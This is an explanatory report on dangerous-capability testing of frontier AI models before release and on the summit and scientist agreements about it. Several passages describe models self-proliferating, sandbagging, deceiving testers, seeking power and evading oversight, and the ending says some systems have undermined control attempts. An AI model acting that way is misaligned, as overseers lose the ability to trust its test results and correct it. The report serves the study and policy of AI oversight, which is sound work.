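# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release: what the international consensus says and which threats it covers

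## What a dangerous-capability test is and when it can be run

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests themselves, usually before releasing a model to the public, and increasingly bring in outside testers. Some of those testers work at government AI safety or security institutes.

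Developers need such tests because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one. A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires its abilities during training on enormous collections of text, images and other data. A model that learns to write useful programs also learns to write harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand little of how models work inside. People therefore mostly have to find out what a model can do by trying it.

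Later work usually traces the method to 2023. In May of that year, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, persuasion and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its maker's computers and pay its own running costs. The paper defined extreme harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A few such tests already existed. A team called ARC Evals, for example, had checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) then put the proposal into practice. According to the literature reviews in two later test designs, *FUSE* (2026) and *ANCHOR* (2026), it tested Google's Gemini models on capabilities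 including cyberattack, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls capability tests "almost ubiquitous" now but says their rigour varies greatly.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model that can write a program to exploit a security flaw has a capability. If someone asks it to speed up a slow server and it breaks into a neighbouring machine to do so, it has also shown a propensity to cause harm without being asked. A third question is whether the company's safeguards work, for example whether the model refuses a criminal's request and whether a filter catches the answer if it doesn't.

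A model's capabilities and its safeguards need separate tests. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, distinguishes "maximal capability" tests, which look for the most a model can do with its protections off, from safeguard tests, which measure what a user can still get from it with them on. A model that passes only the safeguard tests may still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who can remove the protections. For this reason, Shevlane and colleagues suggested the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody will misuse it or that it will misbehave by itself.

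Propensity is harder to test than capability. One success proves that a model can do something, whereas good behaviour has to hold in every setting the model may encounter. In an example from Shevlane and colleagues, a chatbot says it does not object to being switched off, but this is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

### The three threats

The most familiar threat is that a model could help attackers. It may let a person with modest training attempt something that used to take an expert, or let an expert do it faster. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine.

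Models may also act on their own. A model that runs programs and uses the internet could pursue a goal that nobody gave it, evade the people overseeing it, or acquire money and computing power. The most extreme case is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

People could also lose control gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and Casper and Mindermann count it as a form of loss of control. It could happen without any single model doing anything alarming. Shevlane and colleagues left such structural dangers out of their proposal because these depend heavily on factors outside the model.

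### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the biological literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The VCT has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about what goes wrong in virology laboratories. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the VCT is aimed at practical laboratory know-how. Testers put the questions to the model and compare its score with that of human experts. The results are easy to reproduce and to compare between models. But a score can mislead if the questions have leaked into the training data, and answering questions correctly does not show an ability to carry out a plan.

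To test more directly how a model acts, testers give it a goal and a set of tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Software passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results until the model finishes or runs out of time. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the goal is to find a hidden piece of text by breaking through a practice system's defences. Other tasks ask the model to find an unknown flaw in software and build a complete attack on it, or to do a research engineer's work. Isolation is important. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test of whether a model can self-proliferate could let it do so.

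Neither method shows what a person could do with the model's help, so some researchers run uplift studies, which are designed like clinical trials. They give one group of volunteers the model and another only ordinary resources such as web search, set both the same task and compare the results. Zhang describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. Uplift studies measure what matters most for misuse, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes them as extremely resource-intensive and perhaps not feasible for every model. It also notes that they can overstate the risk, whereas most biases in testing understate it, because organisers give volunteers a clear goal, materials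 and sometimes a laboratory, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

The last method is probing by specialists, or red-teaming. Virologists or security experts play the attacker and follow up whatever looks promising, such as whether the model can plan a new experiment or tell a good idea from a poor one. They can find dangers that no question set anticipated, which testers can then measure more systematically. Much depends on who the specialists are and how long they have. Their reports also rarely compare the results with what the same people could have done using conventional tools, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) identifies this gap as the reason for measuring uplift separately.

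### Elicitation and thresholds

Suppose a company has trained a model called Alder. (Alder and all its numbers are invented.) The company has promised extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. This kind of promise is called a capability threshold, and the published policy that contains it is called a safety framework. A computer cannot score whether a model would "significantly help" someone, so the company uses a proxy test of 100 questions about failed virology experiments. Practising virologists answer 40 correctly on average. If Alder answers at least 40 correctly, the company will treat the threshold as close and either add the safeguards or test further.

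On the first run, Alder gets 12 right and declines to answer 60. The testers then switch to a version of Alder trained less to refuse, and the score rises to 31. Finally, they let that version reason for longer, give it a search tool for scientific papers, and take the most common of ten answers to each question, which raises the score to 43. The last two runs use the same model and questions, so the difference comes from the testers' effort, which is called elicitation. Without enough of it, the company would record Alder as safely below the threshold.

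How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on which attackers the company is worried about. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching what those attackers could realistically achieve, with some margin because users often discover better techniques within months of a launch. This advice is hard to apply when the attacker is only vaguely described. Zhang reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found one, from the company Magic, that specified an attacker with an undergraduate's skill in computer science, three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some described no attacker at all. The number of attempts to allow in a test also depends on the attacker, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is little use to someone who can make only five.

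A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Testers therefore investigate unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones.

### From training to open weights

Alder's developer can test it at several stages. The first is training, which takes weeks or months. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test smaller predecessors before training, then test the model itself at intervals during training, and pause if the results were bad enough. Early snapshots are difficult to judge because a model may fail a question set only because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Developers therefore watch simpler signals, such as how well the model predicts the next word of a scientific text. The fullest capability tests usually come later, after Alder has learned to follow instructions but before the company adds safeguards.

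The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start using Alder, perhaps to write code or help build its successor. An attacker with few resources cannot reach the model yet, so the Forum reasons that tests for that sort of misuse can wait until nearer the launch. It does not extend this reasoning to every danger. A model that takes unexpected actions or can deceive its testers may cause trouble inside the company, and a well-equipped adversary might steal the model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that highly capable models might need testing before internal use, for example to see whether they can slip subtle vulnerabilities into a company's code.

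A few selected outsiders, including trusted customers and independent testers, then get access. How much the testers can learn depends on the terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, and proposed three levels of access. At the lowest level, testers can only send Alder inputs and read its outputs. At the highest, they can examine its internals and receive comprehensive information about it. Some companies give these outsiders access while their own tests are still running, if early results suggest little risk.

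The company then offers Alder to the public, through an app or a connection that other companies can build on. The public uses a system that combines Alder with filters, web access and other tools, so a test of the bare model may not describe it. Safeguard tests belong at this stage and need repeating whenever the company adds a tool or retrains the model. Testing also continues after the launch, because users find uses that nobody tried. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could make it perform significantly better. If something similar turns up in Alder, the company can still tighten a filter, cut off a user or withdraw the model.

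The company loses those options if it publishes Alder's weights. Anyone can then download Alder, run it where the company cannot monitor it and retrain it, and the company cannot recall the copies. A test before open-weight release therefore has to cover what malicious users could turn Alder into. Casper and Mindermann list such tests, including deliberate retraining for harm, among their research priorities. OpenAI examined how well its gpt-oss models resisted tampering before it published their weights in August 2025. Zhang reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how.

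The phrase "before deployment" is therefore imprecise. Shevlane and colleagues define deployment as making a model available for use, such as in a product or an online service, but they also refer to deployments inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts internal use as deployment, and it uses "model release" only for giving others access to the underlying model, by download or through an online connection. In the plainest sense, release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it.

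Suppose a company's staff start using a model called Alder in March, outside testers get it in May, the public gets it in June, and the company publishes the weights in December. A test in late May comes before deployment if "deployment" means the public launch. If it means first use, the test is more than two months late, and any harm Alder could do inside the company may already have happened. The May results would not settle whether to publish the weights in December unless the testers had tried retraining the model and running it without its filters.

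## What governments and companies have agreed about testing

In November 2023 the UK government brought political leaders, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first international AI summit. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later summits, and Switzerland will host the next one. Most of what governments and companies have jointly agreed about testing is in the texts from these meetings, none of which is a treaty.

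### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Bletchley summit produced two texts on testing. Different groups agreed to them, and only the narrower group mentioned testing before deployment.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants. The countries are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

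These governments affirmed that the developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through "safety testing" and "evaluations". They wrote that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", but they did not say when the testing or evaluations should happen. A company that first tested a model for dangerous capabilities a month after launching it could therefore claim to have met those terms.

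The governments were concerned about deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought the harm could be catastrophic. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities. Their own shared agenda included evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, though they noted that national approaches might differ. They did not agree on what a developer should do if a test found dangerous capabilities.

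A smaller group met the next day to discuss testing. The UK Government chaired the meeting and summarised its outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, India, Brazil and fifteen other countries that had joined the declaration did not take part.

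This group acknowledged that developers and governments should rigorously assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed", including by testing for harmful capabilities. Developers would devise and run tests. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also test the models developed in their countries, within their own laws. They planned to share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. The tests would cover national security, public safety and capabilities that might cause significant harm to society.

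China's support at Bletchley is good evidence that its government thinks developers should test their most powerful models, but it does not show that China agreed to testing before release. Ten other countries and the EU made that commitment, and they did not agree on what should happen if tests found a model dangerous. If the UK found that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon, the chair's statement would not require anyone to delay the model's release.

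The word "deployed" was also ambiguous from the start. In the press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (UK Government, 2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak instead described an agreement to test models "before and after they are released". The chair's statement contains no definition that settles whether the participants meant internal or public deployment.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

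The companies went further at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen organisations signed voluntary commitments. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

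The signatories promised to assess a model's risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The qualification applies only to training, so the promise to assess a model before deployment is unconditional. In these assessments, each company would consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well its safeguards work. It would also consider internal and external test results, but only "as appropriate". A company could therefore rely on its own staff's tests without breaking this part of the agreement. However, the signatories separately affirmed that they would use current best practices, including both internal and external red-teaming.

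The companies also agreed to set thresholds, levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. They would explain how they chose each threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close a model was to crossing a threshold. They could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk or by the safeguards around the model, among other things, but somebody should be able to check whether a model had crossed it. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters would contribute "as appropriate". The commitments don't list which dangers to test for, so one company could set a threshold for biological weapons while another left them out.

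A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose further testing confirmed that Alder, the invented model from the previous section, had crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons. The developer would first try to reduce the risk. It could train Alder to refuse more requests, filter its answers and secure its weights against theft. If the developer judged that these measures brought the remaining risk below its threshold, it could release Alder and still keep its commitment. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" only "in the extreme", where no safeguards would reduce the risk enough.

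This is the clearest consequence of a bad result in any of the summit texts, but the company largely controls whether it applies. The company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. As a partial check on this discretion, the signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, explain any later change of approach and report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate extent, but they would share more with trusted outsiders such as their home governments.

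The commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so the deadline for the assessment could be either first use inside the company or the public launch. The promise to stop depends less on this definition because it covers developing a model as well as deploying it. A developer that found an unmanageable danger while only its own staff were using a model would have to stop working on it, even if it counted only the public launch as deployment. The UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave a narrower account in the UK Government press release that closed the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying the companies were establishing thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models".

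Four more companies have signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* since. The UK Government's official page records additions on 7 February 2025 and none after that. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. With Zhipu, three Chinese developers have now promised to assess their models before deployment, although their government has not endorsed this in these texts. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the twenty signatories. Some signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven that had yet to publish one.

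### What ministers agreed in Seoul

The day after the companies made their commitments, 27 countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The signatories were the original Bletchley countries except Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand. China attended and, according to the UK Government, discussed AI safety with the others, but did not sign.

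The ministers described the dangers much more precisely than the leaders had at Bletchley. They were concerned about models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might have the capability or propensity to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They added that assessing these risks may mean measuring what a model can do "without appropriate mitigations", as maximal-capability tests do.

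The ministers in Seoul promised less on testing than the smaller Bletchley group had. The Bletchley group recognised a growing government role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" before and after deployment. The Seoul ministers recognised a role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, which a government can do without making sure that any happen. They also did not say when these evaluations should take place.

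The ministers' one new task was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the capabilities and levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Shared thresholds of this kind would have limited each company's freedom to set its own, but the ministers did not say what would happen if a model crossed one.

The agreements from Bletchley and Seoul compare as follows.

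| Text | Who tests | When | Dangers named | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Developers | No time given | Misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Nothing agreed |
| Chair's statement on safety testing, 2023 | Developers, with governments seeing that outsiders test too | Before and after deployment | Threats to national security and public safety; significant societal harm | Nothing agreed |
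| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Developers, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | Severe risks, which each company defines | Add safeguards; stop if they cannot keep the risk below the company's threshold |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Outside evaluators, whose work governments promote | No time given | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Nothing agreed; governments to work on shared thresholds |

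None of these texts includes a test for a gradual loss of human control. The chair's statement comes closest with its reference to "significant societal harms", but those are still harms arising from the capabilities of a model under test.

### Paris, New Delhi and Shanghai

The summits' emphasis changed in February 2025, when participants from more than 100 countries met in Paris. The new priorities are clear from the title of the resulting text, AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Like the earlier summits, it covered only civil uses of AI. Business Standard (2025) reported that the summit called for urgent action on inequality and support for countries building their own AI capacity, as well as a focus on safety and security. It also reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed,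 but the US and the UK refused. They were the two governments that had announced testing institutes at Bletchley.

Both countries returned to endorse the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, including China and Russia, together with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Far more countries endorsed this declaration than the one at Bletchley, but they agreed on nothing about testing models for dangerous capabilities, before or after release. On safety, they recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Its benchmarks might help someone test a model, but no endorser committed to using them.

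Leading AI companies made two promises of their own in New Delhi. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), they committed to "multilingual and contextual evaluations". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) explained that the aim was inclusion. An evaluation of how well a chatbot works in Tamil, for example, will not show whether it can help somebody attack a power station. The companies' other promise was to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, which would help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills.

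The New Delhi text doesn't include danger tests, which partly reflects what a wider range of governments wants. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Countries without large AI developers have little to test, but they could gain a lot from access to the technology. Singh and colleagues, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, trace the same change across the summits, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

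China hosted its own meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, outside the summit series, with representatives from more than 100 countries and international organisations. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) urges leading AI companies to build "necessary guardrails" into their models, ensure "the safe deployment of frontier models" and guard against systemic risks. It also calls for keeping AI under human control, preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing it, and setting clear limits on what AI agents may decide for themselves.

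These are many of the same dangers that ministers discussed in Seoul. But the Shanghai text does not mention testing models, so it names no tester, sets no deadline and gives no procedure for a bad result. "Safe deployment" presumably requires some way of finding out whether a model is safe. The nearest references are to technical monitoring and early warning of risks, which could include capability tests but could equally mean watching for problems after release. Chinese institutions are interested in testing, however. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and expertise at a UN-backed summit in Geneva that month.

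Neither of the 2026 conference texts renews the 2023 agreement on testing before deployment. A small group of governments made that agreement, 27 countries weakened it in Seoul, and the New Delhi declaration omits it. The most specific remaining promise is in the companies' Seoul commitments, which cover only twenty organisations.

### The government institutes

Governments were also building organisations to do the testing. At Bletchley, Sunak argued that the public should not depend on AI companies to "mark their own homework", and the UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models and research their risks. Its first milestone was to have a process ready for evaluating the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024. At the same summit, the US announced an institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China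 and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Singapore agreed to work with the British institute on testing tools.

An institute needs access to a model to test it, and the summits gave no government the right to demand access. The US institute negotiates access with developers. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it announced agreements on pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. They list no agreements with Meta or Amazon, which also signed the Seoul commitments.

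On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under its voluntary framework, developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to "covered frontier models" before release. Officials decide through a classified process which models qualify. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or any requirement for government clearance before release.

Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The only stated purpose of the access is to identify which models the framework covers. The Treasury leads, along with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consultative role. When Tanner and colleagues wrote in August, it was unclear whether the new access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run separately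 from them. If they run separately, an agency could have a model for a month without asking the government's specialist testers to examine it.

How much testers could learn in thirty days would also depend on the kind of access they had. Those who received only the filtered public version of a model might spend much of the month trying to get past its refusals.

The institutes have agreed to cooperate internationally rather than set up a common testing service. In an annex that the Australian Government published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the EU and the ten countries from the chair's statement stated their ambition to form a network. They suggested that members might share information about models' capabilities, exchange or jointly create evaluations, and make their methods compatible.

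The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not China. The members planned to develop common best practices for testing and shared approaches to interpreting results, which would make different institutes' results easier to compare. They said this "may include" joint tests and sharing findings from national tests, "as appropriate". The mission statement gave the network no right of access to any company's model and no procedure for acting on a dangerous result.

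At a discussion after the summer's summits in July 2026, participants from government, business and research generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed in addition to government institutes, Tanner and colleagues report. The participants also wanted more data from AI systems in everyday use, which tests before release cannot supply.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and China, whose companies build many of the most capable models, began talking about AI risk separately from the summits. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an early meeting in Switzerland in 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials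 tended to see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". The two countries still agreed later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Talks between the US and China revived in May 2026 after both governments became alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the strongest models from malicious non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The planned protocol addressed the risk of models helping attackers, but it was not yet a plan to compare tests.

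In September the US and China agreed to continue their discussions and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports one expert's view that the likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining access to websites or other internet resources without permission. Each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Such a channel could limit the damage from a model acting on its own, but it could not replace testing before release because it would be used after something had gone wrong.

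Testing did not come up until November, when Bessent said the US and China "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state news agency's report on his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. If China confirms the plan, it will go beyond what its government accepted at Bletchley, because the 2023 declaration did not specify when models should be tested. But Bessent was describing an American expectation that the two governments would share methods, which they could do without promising to test any particular model, show each other the results or delay a release.

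Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI vary. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. This is weak evidence of a new testing commitment, since guardrails can also mean filters, restrictions on use or human supervision. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

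On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would not let anything "control or stifle" the technology, though he also said that people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully. That position is compatible with exchanging testing methods, but much harder to reconcile with a shared rule requiring companies to hold back models that fail. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

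## What international groups of scientists have agreed about testing

Scientists have asked for stricter testing than most governments have accepted. Many of their proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior researchers from China and the West draft a joint statement over a few days. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

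The statements are not binding. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an overview on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the Safe AI Forum supports the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Some signatories, however, work for AI developers, including Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu.

### Oxford, 2023: proof before deployment

The scientists published their first statement on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, contains the text and lists 19 signatories. They wanted governments to require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits of their information security and their models' safety, but did not say when these audits should happen.

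They were more exact about proof, saying that developers would have to satisfy regulators before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, that their systems would not cross certain red lines. In the Chinese version, which is a little stronger, developers must prove this to get the regulators' approval, which amounts to a licence. Under the commitments companies made in Seoul seven months later, each company judges its own results.

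If a system crossed a red line, its owners would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately, which would be nearly impossible for an open-weight model. The signatories also wanted mandatory registration of highly capable models, including open-source copies and modified versions, but registration would mainly help officials find owners who obeyed the law.

The threats they had in mind included terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI systems escaping human control. They also wrote that "[e]ven aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions", where "aligned" means a system does what its designers intend. This risk is close to what researchers now call gradual disempowerment, but the proposed audits would probably not detect it. A model that followed its owners' instructions could pass a safety audit, however much influence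 people later handed over to it.

### Beijing, 2024: five red lines

The scientists defined their red lines at the second meeting, in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly agreed to this and helped.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
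- None should substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could, or would, cross the other lines.

These lines need different kinds of evidence. Testers can put a model in a sandbox and see whether it manages to copy itself, but its propensity to seek power is harder to test. The line on weapons is about uplift, meaning how much the model helps a user, which depends on who the user is and what they already know. The last line protects the tests themselves, because a model that could reliably underperform on purpose would make every other result suspect.

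The signatories say developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They could do this with rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Since researchers still understand little about how large models work internally, developers would have to rely mostly on evaluations for now.

The Beijing demands on testing imply that it should happen before release, but they don't include the phrase "before deployment". The scientists wanted methods of measurement to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a line, and they wanted rules that would stop companies from developing or deploying such systems. A test after launch would hardly serve that purpose.

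The scientists were more specific about enforcement, proposing that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules good enough. The FAR.AI overview, which is the organisers' own account, reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the statement to them the next day. The Chinese-hosted conference of July 2026 did not adopt a testing requirement.

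Several industry figures signed in Beijing, including Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments two months later, but ByteDance did not.

### Venice, 2024: why testing is not enough

The Venice meeting in September 2024 produced the most detailed proposal of the series. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists asked states to require regular testing for dangerous capabilities, with independent audits before deployment. The auditors would need enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims, which is much more access than many outside testers get today.

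The amount of scrutiny would depend on early-warning thresholds, the capability levels at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Alder, the invented model, answered 43 of 100 virology questions correctly after its testers had tried hard to draw out its best performance. If the threshold were 40, the developer would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Test scores alone would not be enough. The developer might have to estimate how likely Alder was to help someone make a weapon, show how its safeguards reduced that chance, and explain how the company's incentives favoured safety.

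Below the threshold, Alder would need only limited testing. The scientists wrote that testing gives "only [...] a coarse-grained understanding of a model", so they wanted safety cases for the most advanced systems. But their scheme relies on tests to decide which systems those are. Alder scored 31 on an earlier run, before the testers let it reason for longer and search scientific papers. A developer that stopped there would have put a dangerous model in the lighter category and not been asked for a safety case.

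The scientists said that testing, evaluation and assurance before deployment "are not sufficient". One reason they gave was that AI systems will increasingly interact with people and with each other, which may create risks that are hard to predict. They therefore wanted monitoring after deployment, central records of AI incidents, and automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone ran it in a setting its safety case did not cover. They also suggested reporting on how far critical systems had come to depend on AI. This reporting, which would take place after release, is one of the few measures in any of these documents that could help detect a gradual loss of human control.

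The Oxford signatories had said that developers should satisfy regulators before deployment. In Venice they were less firm about who decides, and wrote only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case for a model above the threshold, "prior to further training or deployment". If a state did require approval, a developer might need it just to continue training.

### Shanghai, 2025: models that deceive

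The earlier statements mostly described loss of control as a future risk, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the propensity to undermine their makers' attempts to control them.

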